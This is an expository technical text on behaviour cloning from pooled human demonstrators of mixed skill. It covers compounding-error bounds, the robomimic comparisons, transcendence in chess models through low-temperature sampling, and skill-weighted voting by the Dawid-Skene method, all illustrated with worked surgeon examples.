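Demonstrators in a real pool seldom supply equal amounts of data. In *VILD*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) write the policy that ordinary methods learn as a sum over demonstrators, each weighted by p(k), the probability that a demonstration came from demonstrator k. They expect this policy to achieve average performance, as do Beliaev and colleagues. The weight reflects each person's share of the data, not their skill. If the best of the three surgeons supplies 10% of the data and the others 45% each, the copy errs 13.7% of the time. If the best supplies 60% and the others 20% each, it errs 7.2% of the time.

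A slow surgeon's operation also counts for more in training, because the objective adds up errors over recorded moments and a longer operation contains more moments. In Michigan, the lowest-rated surgeons took 40% longer over a gastric bypass than the highest-rated, so each of their operations would count for 40% more. But the top-rated surgeons also did more than twice as many operations a year. If an engineer recorded everything for a year, and each surgeon's other operations took as long as their bypasses, a top-rated surgeon would supply about 1.6 times as much data as a low-rated one. The data would then be weighted slightly towards skilled surgeons. It is likely to be weighted towards less skilled demonstrators where experts' time is expensive and amateurs are easy to recruit, which Tangkaratt and colleagues regard as the usual situation.

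### When the mean of two sound movements is unsound

Proposition 1 describes a copy that does what some demonstrator would have done. A policy trained on squared error may not, because it outputs the mean of the demonstrators' movements. As in the earlier blood vessel example, that mean may be a movement that none of them made.

Datres and colleagues mention a case from robot control in which averaging can fail for purely geometric reasons. A jointed arm can often reach the same point in more than one way. For example, an arm with two 20 cm segments can put its tip 20 cm straight ahead by turning the shoulder 60° up and bending the elbow 120° down, or by turning the shoulder 60° down and bending the elbow 120° up. If half the demonstrations use each posture, the mean shoulder and elbow angles are both zero, so the arm straightens and its tip ends up 40 cm away instead of 20. If the engineer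 had recorded the position of the tip instead of the joint angles, the two postures would have looked identical and averaging would have done no harm.

Experiments partly support the worry. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies on demonstrations from six people. Their standard policy described the next movement as a combination of several bell curves, which can represent several separate options. Replacing this with a single predicted movement lowered success rates on the data from several people, in one task by 58% of the original rate.

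It's less clear that averaging explains the fall. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that generate an action from random noise with policies that predict one action directly, on 28 benchmarks. It attributes the generative policies' advantage mainly to two features of training working together, injecting noise and refining the action over several supervised steps. If this is right, a generative policy can do better even where the demonstrators all do the same thing, so its advantage is little evidence of how often people's movements average badly. Averaging can ruin a movement, but on present evidence it doesn't cause most of the failures of robots trained on pools.

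### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Every copy, even a copy of one excellent surgeon, is also subject to compounding error. Demonstrations cover only the situations that demonstrators get into. A small error may put the copy in a situation that no recording shows. Its predictions are worse there, and the next error takes it further from the recorded situations.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad it can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps when tested on the expert's own recordings. If J is the expected total cost, π the policy and π* the expert, then

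J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task has both more chances for a first error and more steps for that error to ruin. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a policy errs once in 1,000. If errors did no further damage, the policy would average 0.1 errors per task. If the first error ruins every later step, the expected number of ruined steps is about 5, and the bound allows 10. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the expected number to about 20 and the bound to 40. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so no better proof can remove it for all policies with a given ε.

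Tangkaratt and colleagues argue that pooling demonstrators makes the problem worse, because people with different levels of skill get into very different situations. An imitator might follow a skilled surgeon into a tight space and then move as a novice would, a combination neither of them demonstrated.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revise the older analysis. They study cloning with cross-entropy, which they call log loss, and they count whole recordings in which the copy ever departs from the expert instead of counting wrong steps. Until the first departure, copy and expert are in the same situations, so unfamiliar situations can't cause it. Once it happens, the most the copy can lose is the total reward available in the task, R. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

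shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recordings and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, one of which must be the expert's. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with the task's length T, so the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T². If the only reward is for completing the task, the bound does not depend on length. The result requires a network that uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all do. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the copy's shortfall.

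This is good news for someone copying a single consistent expert, but less so for someone copying a pool. To a network that isn't told who is operating, surgeons who act differently in the same situation look like one expert who acts at random. Foster and colleagues prove that, for such an expert, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length when every step is rewarded. In the worst case, the shortfall also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of recordings, so cutting it to a tenth can take 100 times as many recordings instead of 10 times as many. The requirement that the learner's policies include the expert's is also a problem, because a policy without memory can't represent a group of surgeons who each keep to their own style throughout an operation, however much data it is trained on.

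Robots face an additional problem because their movements are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a learner cannot match a consistent expert with continuous actions as closely as Foster and colleagues' result requires. In the problems they construct, a smooth policy that predicts one action at a time makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the expert is smooth and consistent and the system naturally damps disturbances. An error that grows by 10% at each step, for example, is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

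These are worst cases, and the walking figure did not have this problem, although its movements are also continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues find that predicting several movements at a time reduces the growth of errors, as do diffusion models, which helps explain why suturing robots use such methods. They also prove that simple behavioural cloning avoids the worst of the compounding if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible situations. Compounding error is therefore an argument for pools as well as against them, because a varied pool might provide some of that spread. A clumsy demonstrator who drifts off course and returns, for example, has recorded how to return.

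### The robomimic comparison

In the 2021 study that produced the robomimic data and software, Mandlekar and colleagues tested how weaker demonstrators affect a policy. Six people remotely steered a simulated robot arm through several tasks, each recording 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers graded two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse" based on their experience, then trained policies on each group and on combinations of groups. In the Can task, the robot moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In Square, which requires more precision, it fits a square nut over a rod.

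The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The plain policies based each action only on the current situation, while the others used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. The last row uses separate data from a single experienced operator.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
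| Worse | 100 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay | 100 | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better | 100 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 74.7 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| All six operators | 300 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

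The plain policies' results mostly fit this view. On Square, adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' doubled the data but cut the success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, somewhat above the 40.4% average of the two groups' separate results. The Can results fit less well, because the pool of all six operators slightly outperformed the better group alone.

The policies with memory improved with every addition. On Square, adding the same worse demonstrations raised their success rate from 66.0% to 73.3%, and using all six operators raised it to 78.0%. Memory also helped more on the pool of six than on the single operator's data, adding about 25 points on Square compared with about 5. This would make sense if memory lets a policy keep acting like one operator instead of switching between them. But memory must also help in other ways, because in a long two-arm task it raised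 the success rate from 17.3% to 71.3% on the single operator's data, where there was nobody to switch to.

Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each figure is the average of three training runs. For each run, the researchers tested the policy throughout training, with 50 attempts per test, and reported the best result, which overstates every policy's performance.

Robomimic also tests Proposition 1 less directly than it seems to, because the proposition compares a copy with the people it copies, while robomimic compares copies with one another. *CuraEval* (2026), a study of how to select among the demonstrations, reports that all those for Can and Square were successful. The plain policy trained on the worse operators still failed at Square 78% of the time, and it can't have learned this by copying failures. Mandlekar and colleagues report that the weaker operators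 took longer, and their slower and less consistent movements were probably harder for the network to learn. Weak demonstrators can thus do harm both by making errors that the system copies and by being difficult to copy, and robomimic mainly measures the difficulty of copying.

Other pools also contain actual errors. For *RoboDrop*, a 2026 study of how to select robot data, researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each of four real tasks, 20 of them by non-experts. Many of the non-experts' recordings include failed grasps and unnecessary movements, which a policy can learn to repeat.

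### Newer robot models

Robot models have grown a great deal since robomimic, and engineers now train them on large collections of demonstrations before adapting them to a task. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how differences between demonstrators affect one such model, GO-1. Its training collection, AgiBot World, contains over a million demonstrations from skilled operators who all used the same type of robot. The study is therefore better evidence about differences in habit than about incompetence.

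Shi and colleagues distinguish between differences in path and differences in speed. They consider differences in path worth keeping because these differences represent real strategies, such as approaching an object from the left or from the right. But operators who follow the same path at different speeds give the network conflicting examples of how far to move next. To remove the conflict, Shi and colleagues trained a second network to predict the usual speed in each situation, then stretched or compressed each short sequence of movements in the training data to match that speed.

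The average score on four household tasks, with partial credit for unfinished attempts, rose from 0.46 to 0.53. The same gain would otherwise have taken 2.5 times as much data in the first stage of training. Pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32, and wiping a table least, from 0.66 to 0.70. In a separate test on two of the tasks, 60 adjusted demonstrations gave better results than 120 unadjusted ones.

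So even skilled operators' recordings can interfere with one another when an engineer pools them. Yet the remedy also used averaging, because the second network minimized squared error and so learned the operators' mean speed. The mean speed is a sensible one, whereas averaging a left and a right approach may give a path that hits the object. The method would not suit tasks such as table tennis, in which speed is part of the skill.

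Newer work also suggests that a demonstrator's value depends partly on what the policy observes. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), novices used a remote-controlled robot hand to put a mug in a box. They succeeded less often than experts and were less consistent between attempts. The researchers separately varied how the screen showed the hand to the operators and what the trained policy observed. One set of novice demonstrations gave the worst of three results, 46.3% success, when the policy observed a cloud of points in space. The same set gave the best result, 57.3%, when the policy observed the positions of the hand's fingertips and joints. An engineer who had tried only the point cloud would have concluded that these demonstrations should be discarded.

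### Whether more data makes up for lower quality

Defenders of large pools reply that quantity matters more than these comparisons suggest. The realistic choice is often between 100 demonstrations from experts and 1,000 from a mixed group, since few projects could get 1,000 from either group.

Robomimic partly supports this view. Among policies with memory, the one trained on all 300 demonstrations of Square beat the one trained on the better operators' 100, but the one trained on the experienced operator's 200 did better still, at 84.0%. Adding 100 demonstrations from the worse group to the better group's 100 raised performance by 7.3 points, while using 200 from the experienced operator gave 18 points more than the better group's 100. By this measure, a worse demonstration was worth about two-fifths of a good one. The figure is very approximate, since a single operator's data is also more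 consistent, but it suggests that weak demonstrations were worth having if they cost less than two-fifths as much as good ones.

Variety can also matter more than relevance. Shi and colleagues trained GO-1 on three samples, each a tenth of AgiBot World. The model scored an average of 0.33 when trained on a sample restricted to a few settings, and 0.36 on one restricted to the tasks most like the test. It scored 0.46 on a sample spread over every task, even though fewer of those demonstrations involved the skills the test required. However, the samples differed in their variety of tasks and places, while the operators were equally skilled throughout. A project can have that variety without recruiting weaker people. Variety also doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues cite the developers of OpenVLA, another robot model, who found that the model improved when they removed DROID, a collection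 recorded in 52 buildings, from its training data.

The reply and Proposition 1 are compatible, because they concern different sources of failure. A copy fails partly because its demonstrators fail and partly because it has learned imperfectly from them. More data reduces only the second source of failure. In the example of the surgeons who err 2%, 15% and 15% of the time, suppose that imperfect learning adds 20 percentage points to the error rate with 100 recordings, and that this addition is inversely proportional to the number of recordings. With 100 recordings from each surgeon, a copy of the best one errs 22% of the time, while a copy of all three, which has 300 recordings, errs 17.3% of the time. With 1,000 recordings from each, the copy of the best errs 4% of the time and the copy of all three 11.3%. The two are equal at about 154 recordings per surgeon. An engineer with a few dozen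 recordings of a rare operation would do better to use everyone's, but one with thousands of recordings of a common operation would lose most of the best surgeon's advantage by doing so.

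## The view that a pool can outperform its best member

Proposition 1 does not apply to low-temperature sampling, and the case for pools starts there. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether human performance is a ceiling for systems that learn largely by predicting what people would do. Zhang and colleagues answered that it need not be. They use the word transcendence for a copy whose average reward is higher than that of every demonstrator it learned from:

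R(copy) > max R_i

Demonstrators tend to make the same good choices but different mistakes, because a task usually has only a few right choices among many wrong ones. The idea that voting can exploit this pattern predates the work of Zhang and colleagues, who cite research in which a varied team of Go programs, voting on each move, beat a uniform team of individually stronger programs.

### A vote among three surgeons

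Take again the three surgeons who err 2%, 15% and 15% of the time at a decisive step. Suppose that only two actions are possible, one right and one wrong, and that the errors are purely random, so nothing about a particular patient makes them more likely. The trained network gives the wrong action a probability of 10.7%. At a temperature of 0.5 this becomes

0.107² / (0.107² + 0.893²) = 0.014

At a temperature of 0.5, the copy errs 1.4% of the time, less than the best surgeon. It matches that surgeon's error rate at a temperature of about 0.55. At 0.1 it errs less than once in a billion attempts, and its error rate approaches zero as the temperature does. If an operation has five such steps, the copy at 0.5 completes 93.2% of operations without an error, compared with 90.4% for the best surgeon.

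Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote in which, in effect, each surgeon votes many times, once in every recording of that step. If the three surgeons voted only once, at least two of them would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and the best surgeon would do better alone. The copy does better than that single vote because random errors remain a minority over many recordings. Even three surgeons who each erred 40% of the time would produce a copy that never errs, provided their errors were random.

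This requires enough recordings. If the pool contains only three recordings of a kind of situation, each by a randomly chosen surgeon, most of them show the wrong action 3.2% of the time. With five recordings the figure is 1.0%, and with eleven it is 0.04%. A network can also learn from recordings of similar situations, but the vote is still least reliable in rare cases, where reliability is hardest to achieve.

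### What Propositions 2 to 4 prove

Proposition 2 gives the general condition. If a copy that always takes the most probable action in the mixture earns a higher average reward than the best demonstrator, then sampling at any temperature below some threshold also beats the best demonstrator. Otherwise, no such threshold exists. This follows because sampling approaches the most probable action as the temperature falls. The most probable action doesn't have to be right in every situation, only often enough to win on average. Proposition 2 doesn't establish when the most probable action is a good one, but the next two propositions describe cases in which it is.

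In Proposition 3, the data come from one person who knows the right action but sometimes acts at random. With probability ρ this person picks any of the N possible actions with equal chance, and otherwise does the right thing. If f* is the policy of someone who never errs, the noisy person's policy is

f_ρ(a | s) = ρ/N + (1 − ρ) f*(a | s)

Suppose there are ten actions, one of them right, and the person acts at random 80% of the time. The right action then has a probability of 28% and each wrong one 8%. The person fails in 72% of attempts, but a copy sampled at a low enough temperature almost never fails. This works whenever ρ, the probability of acting at random, is below 1, so recordings of a single surgeon are enough to cancel errors if that surgeon's mistakes are scattered.

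In Proposition 4, each of several demonstrators is perfect in one region of the task and guesses everywhere else. With ten surgeons and five possible actions, the one surgeon who knows the region adds 10 percentage points to the right action's share. The other nine guess evenly, which adds 18 points to every action, including the right one. The right action therefore gets 28%, and each wrong action gets 18%. A copy that always picks the most common action outperforms every surgeon as long as its cases come from at least two regions. The right action's lead is small, however, and would disappear if the nine leaned towards the same wrong action.

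### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. From about a billion games played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023, they built three training sets, limited to players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a 50-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, on each set. These models, called ChessFormers, learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

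The researchers rated the models by playing them against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. They first established that three Stockfish levels had Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached about 1500. They surpassed their data only at low temperatures, as Propositions 1 and 2 predict. The researchers elsewhere put the first model nearer 1450, which is still 450 points above the best player in its data. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93% of the points. The third model, trained on players rated below 1500, did not exceed that limit.

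The researchers also looked for the source of the gain. They took 100 games, of about 38 moves each, that the first model had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to 39.95% on average. The gain was small in most positions and above 5 percentage points in some. In one example, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and as the temperature falls, the model settles on the only move that doesn't lose heavily.

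Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from a few decisive positions. Their figures support this moderately well, since a gain of 5 points is not very large compared with an average of 2.15. But the conclusion fits the general effect of low temperature, which was to reduce the model's blunders without making it a strong player. The model played Stockfish's top-ranked move in 29.6% of positions, up from 22.6%, and a third of its moves were still outside Stockfish's top five.

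The researchers acknowledge this limit too, writing that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach or has acquired new abstract reasoning. Their theory also assumes that the model is used in situations that resemble its training data.

### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. Presumably the stronger player knows things that most 1500-rated players don't, and a vote among players who lack that knowledge can't supply it.

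To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in the same position. Their measure is entropy, divided by its largest possible value:

H(s) = −Σ p(a | s) log₂ p(a | s) / log₂ N

Here p(a | s) is the share of players who chose move a in position s, and N is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. The researchers sampled a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per set. Average entropy was highest in the set below 1000 and lowest in the set below 1500, as their explanation requires.

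The measurement has two weaknesses. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so it covers openings and some endgames but little of the middle game, where many blunders happen. Entropy also rises when players choose between equally good moves, even though there is no error for a vote to correct.

A simpler explanation is that all three models reached the same limit. A network of this size that plays without a board might reach about 1500 whatever it learns from, in which case the first two models would surpass the players in their data and the third would not. The paper reports no ChessFormer trained on stronger players, which could have distinguished between the two explanations. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) shows that chess language models can fall far short of their demonstrators. Its copies of individual grandmasters scored between 57.8 and 65.6 out of 100 against Stockfish's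 lowest level, which a grandmaster would beat almost every time. The weakest copies had the smallest training sets, so lack of data explains part of the shortfall. Diversity may still matter, but the failure at 1500 is only weak evidence that it does.

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in a simulation where they controlled the experts' diversity. Each of five artificial experts sorted random points into ten classes using its own distorted version of the true rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The researchers also found that existing language models scored higher on questions about Wikipedia passages when the temperature was lowered. That test had no demonstrators to compare the models with, so it can't show that a model outperformed the best person it imitated.

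### Selecting experts and combining knowledge

Voting is one of several ways a copy can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. In denoising, errors cancel out. In selection, the copy follows whichever demonstrator knows the subject at hand. In generalization, it combines what several demonstrators know to answer a question that none of them could.

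They tested each with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about these facts. In the denoising test, each expert knew a certain share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, drawn independently of the other experts' false beliefs. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. The number of experts matters here in a way it doesn't in Proposition 3, because a surgeon with a false belief makes the same mistake every time and only other surgeons' correct examples can outweigh it, whereas a surgeon with an unsteady hand gets the step right on other days.

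Abreu and colleagues doubt that a vote is enough in practice, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. Selection can help if people mostly speak about what they know. For two demonstrators A and B, the researchers derive the condition

average of (r_A − r_B)(g_A − g_B) > 0

where r is the expected reward each would earn in a situation and g is the share of the data there that each supplies. Whoever is better at something must, on the whole, also supply more of the recordings of it. The earlier example of two surgeons who each operate mostly on the vessels they handle well meets this condition, and there the copy beat both even at temperature 1. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If A is better at everything and supplies most of the data, the product is positive in every situation, yet a copy at temperature 1 still can't beat A.

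In the selection experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own areas. The false beliefs again came from substituting one name for another, so they were probably spread over many different wrong answers, and voting may explain some of the accuracy. *Mixture of Masters* tests the idea with human data, using a chess model built from imitations of five grandmasters and a mechanism that chooses among them. This model played better than models of the same size and design whose components had trained on randomly shuffled games, so keeping the players separate helped.

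Generalization was much harder. The questions required two facts that no single expert knew together, such as who wrote a book and where that person was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out, however, that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert can answer each step.

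### Long tasks recorded with errors

Proposition 3 assumes unlimited data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask how many recordings a learner needs if the demonstrator errs with probability η at each of H steps and the learner wants to match the same person without the errors. They prove that in the worst case the number grows in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(H+2)

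At an error rate of 10%, the factor is 3.5 for a task of 10 steps, about 240 for 50 steps and about 46,000 for 100. But an error changes what happens next, and only about one recording in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without an error. If the later steps of a perfect performance involve situations that only a perfect performance reaches, too few recordings show what to do there for a vote to work.

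Two experiments show the effect. In the first, a small network learned to add 31 numbers step by step from a teacher that had a 20% chance of corrupting each symbol and, after its first error, wrote only random symbols. Ordinary cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. In the second, a language model learned school mathematics from a larger one whose temperature was so high that it solved no problems. The cloned student also solved none, even when the researchers tested its most probable answers. In both experiments, some students did learn when the researchers let them act, always choosing their most probable output, and trained them using the noisy teacher's responses to the situations they reached.

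Both teachers were far worse than any surgeon, and the result describes the worst case. For the three surgeons and their five decisive steps, the factor is only about 2.2. Chess also seems to avoid the worst case, probably because a billion games by weak players include many positions like those that follow a blunder. The result matters most for long, delicate tasks in which one slip changes everything that follows.

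### From chess moves to continuous movement

A chess player chooses from a few dozen legal moves, and many players choose the same one. No two surgeons make exactly the same movement, so a network can't count how often each movement occurs. Instead of counting votes, robotics researchers have estimated the movement that all the demonstrators were attempting, or chosen the movement that has the most others close to it.

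Long before the current theory, Coates, Abbeel and Ng estimated an intended movement in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008). They recorded an expert pilot repeatedly flying aerobatic manoeuvres with a remote-controlled helicopter, and treated each flight as an imperfect copy of a path that the pilot meant to fly but never quite did. Their algorithm alternates between stretching the recordings in time until they line up and estimating the path that best explains them all and is consistent with a model of the helicopter's physics. Averaging the helicopter's position at each moment would not have recovered the intended path, because the pilot flew each attempt at a different pace and the average might be a path that no helicopter can follow.

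A computer controller then flew the estimated path as well as the pilot did, and often better. On the tic-toc, a manoeuvre in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, the controller succeeded at its first attempt and clearly outperformed the pilot's demonstrations. This result is close to a real-world example of Proposition 3, with one person's scattered errors cancelling out. But the algorithm also used the pilot's advice, for example that a flip should stay in one place, and the controller used a model of the physics to compute how to follow the path instead of imitating the pilot's hand movements.

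*Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots using iterative learning* (2010) applied a similar idea to tying a surgical knot. People guided the robot's arms through the task several times, and the researchers extracted one smooth path from the recordings. The robot eventually moved more smoothly than in any demonstration and 7 to 10 times as fast as in the best one. It gained this speed through practice, by repeating the path at gradually higher speeds and correcting its own errors, so cancelling the demonstrators' errors explains at most the smoother path.

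Pearce and colleagues used the other substitute, choosing a movement from the densest cluster. In *KDPE*, Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025) have a trained diffusion policy generate 100 possible sequences of movements at every decision, then pick the one whose end point has the most others nearby. On seven simulated tasks, some with two sets of demonstrations, this raised the average success rate from 84.9% to 88.2% with one type of network and from 79.3% to 81.2% with another. Choosing the most isolated sequence instead lowered the first network's success rate to 71.6%, a drop of 13.3 points compared with the 3.3-point gain from choosing the most typical one.

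If the method cancels demonstrators' errors, it should help more when the pool contains weak demonstrators. In a variant of the tests where one object had a slightly different colour, this held for the robomimic task of fitting a square nut over a rod. With the method, one network gained 0.3 points on data from proficient operators and 10.3 points on data from operators of mixed skill. The other network lost 4.3 points on the proficient data and gained 8.7 on the mixed data. But when the task was moving a drinks can, the first network gained 1.7 points on the proficient data and lost 1.3 on the mixed data. On real robots, the method picked up a soft toy in 48 out of 50 attempts instead of 45, sorted cubes in 44 out of 100 instead of 41, and made coffee in 7 out of 10 instead of 6. All three differences favour the method, but each could easily be due to chance.

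A third option is to start diffusion and similar policies from zero noise, which produces a single, usually typical, movement in each situation. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) reports that this can raise the success rate of an object-handling policy from around 10% to over 70%. Pan and colleagues found almost no effect. On the hardest of their three tasks, hanging a tool on a frame, the policy succeeded 78% of the time from zero noise, 80% from random noise, and 76% when it used the mean of 64 generated movements. The movements formed a single cluster even where the researchers expected two, and those near the centre did no better than the rest. The two results may differ because the policies differed in how much their movements varied, and a vote can remove little variation when the movements are already similar.

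None of the experiments with diffusion and similar policies shows that a robot failed less often than its best demonstrator. The robomimic data for the nut and the can could not have shown this, because every demonstration succeeded. The helicopter and the knot-tying robot did outperform people, but in precision, smoothness and speed. In chess, the demonstrators often blundered, and the models that imitated them won more games than the demonstrators would have. The evidence that a vote improves reliability therefore comes mainly from tasks with a countable set of actions.

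## The view that demonstrators must be weighted by skill

A plain vote counts an expert and a beginner equally. For the three surgeons who err 2%, 15% and 15% of the time, a single vote each gave an error rate of 2.8%, which is worse than following the best surgeon alone. Suppose a step has two possible actions, each of them right equally often, and the surgeons err independently. The most accurate vote then gives surgeon i the weight

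w_i = log((1 − e_i) / e_i)

where e_i is that surgeon's error rate. The best surgeon gets a weight of 3.9 and the other two get 1.7 each, or 3.5 together. The best surgeon therefore always prevails, and the vote errs 2% of the time. If a fourth surgeon joins who also errs 15% of the time, the three weaker surgeons can overrule the best one when they all agree, and the error rate falls to 1.1%.

So a weighted vote can match the best demonstrator, and sometimes do better, with only one recording from each person. But the weights depend on each person's error rate, which engineers seldom know. On this view, imitating a pool of demonstrators can give the reliability of its best members, but only if someone tells the system who they are or it can work this out from the recordings.

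### Estimating error rates without the right answers

The same problem arises when several clinicians examine the same patients and disagree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rate even when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Torrance (1994) points out that treating a senior clinician's answers as correct instead generally makes junior clinicians look worse than they are, because the senior is sometimes wrong too. If a question has two possible answers, and a junior errs on 10% of patients and a senior independently on 5%, they disagree on 14%, so the junior's measured error rate is 14% rather than 10%.

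Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, which can be the majority's answers. It estimates each clinician's accuracy by comparing their answers with this guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to the clinicians who now seem accurate. It then repeats both steps with the revised guess.

Suppose doctors A, B and C each grade the risk of five patients from 1 to 4. For simplicity, assume that each doctor's accuracy is the same for every grade, that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other three grades, and that all four grades are equally common. The last two columns show the most probable grade after one and two rounds of the procedure.

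| Patient | A | B | C | Majority | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 (89%) | 2 (87%) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 (89%) | 1 (87%) |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 (89%) | 3 (87%) |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 (89%) | 4 (87%) |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 (59%) | 2 (49%) |

A agrees with the majority on four patients out of five, and B and C on three each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If patient 5's true grade is 3, A made one particular mistake and B and C were right, which has a probability of (0.2/3) × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.024. If the true grade is 2, A was right and B and C both made the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.8 × (0.4/3)² = 0.014. Each of the remaining grades has a probability of about 0.001. Dividing by the total gives a probability of 59% for grade 3 and 35% for grade 2.

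The majority's answer for patient 5, grade 3, still leads, but by a smaller margin, and this changes the doctors' accuracies. A doctor now gets 0.59 of a correct answer for choosing grade 3 and 0.35 for choosing grade 2. A's accuracy becomes 0.78, and B's and C's fall to about 0.5. With these accuracies, grade 2 overtakes grade 3 by 49% to 42%, so the procedure overrules the majority. This happens because B and C each agree with A on two patients but with each other on only one.

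If the rounds continue, A's estimated accuracy rises to 100% and the others' falls to 40%. Five patients are too few to justify that much confidence in A. The algorithm is guaranteed to find only the best-fitting explanation near its starting point, although Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes the result as a local optimum. The full model also requires more data than this example, because it estimates how often each clinician gives each answer for each true grade. This lets it allow for a doctor who habitually grades patients as healthier than they are.

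According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the model's key assumption is that once the true answer is fixed, one person's answer carries no information about another's. Hard cases break this assumption because a blurred scan, for example, makes everyone more likely to err. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, therefore add a difficulty level for each case. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the procedure's error rate can be exponentially small, but also finds that the procedure performs worse when its assumptions are wrong, while majority voting is robust to such violations.

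### One intention, different amounts of noise

Applying this idea to surgeons' movements is harder, because two surgeons rarely face exactly the same situation. Beliaev and colleagues add that each action changes the situations that follow, and that the best policy may involve several good actions instead of one. Because an algorithm can't compare the demonstrators' answers in a table, it has to learn a policy and their skills together, using a network that generalises between similar situations.

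In VILD, the method that Tangkaratt and colleagues proposed, every demonstrator intends the same expert action but carries it out with a different amount of noise. If a is the intended movement and u is what demonstrator k did, then u scatters around a in a bell curve whose width σ_k measures that person's lack of skill. When the algorithm works out what a person intended, a deviation costs

(u − a)² / 2σ_k²

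so it stays close to a steady demonstrator's recorded movement and allows itself to depart further from a shaky one's.

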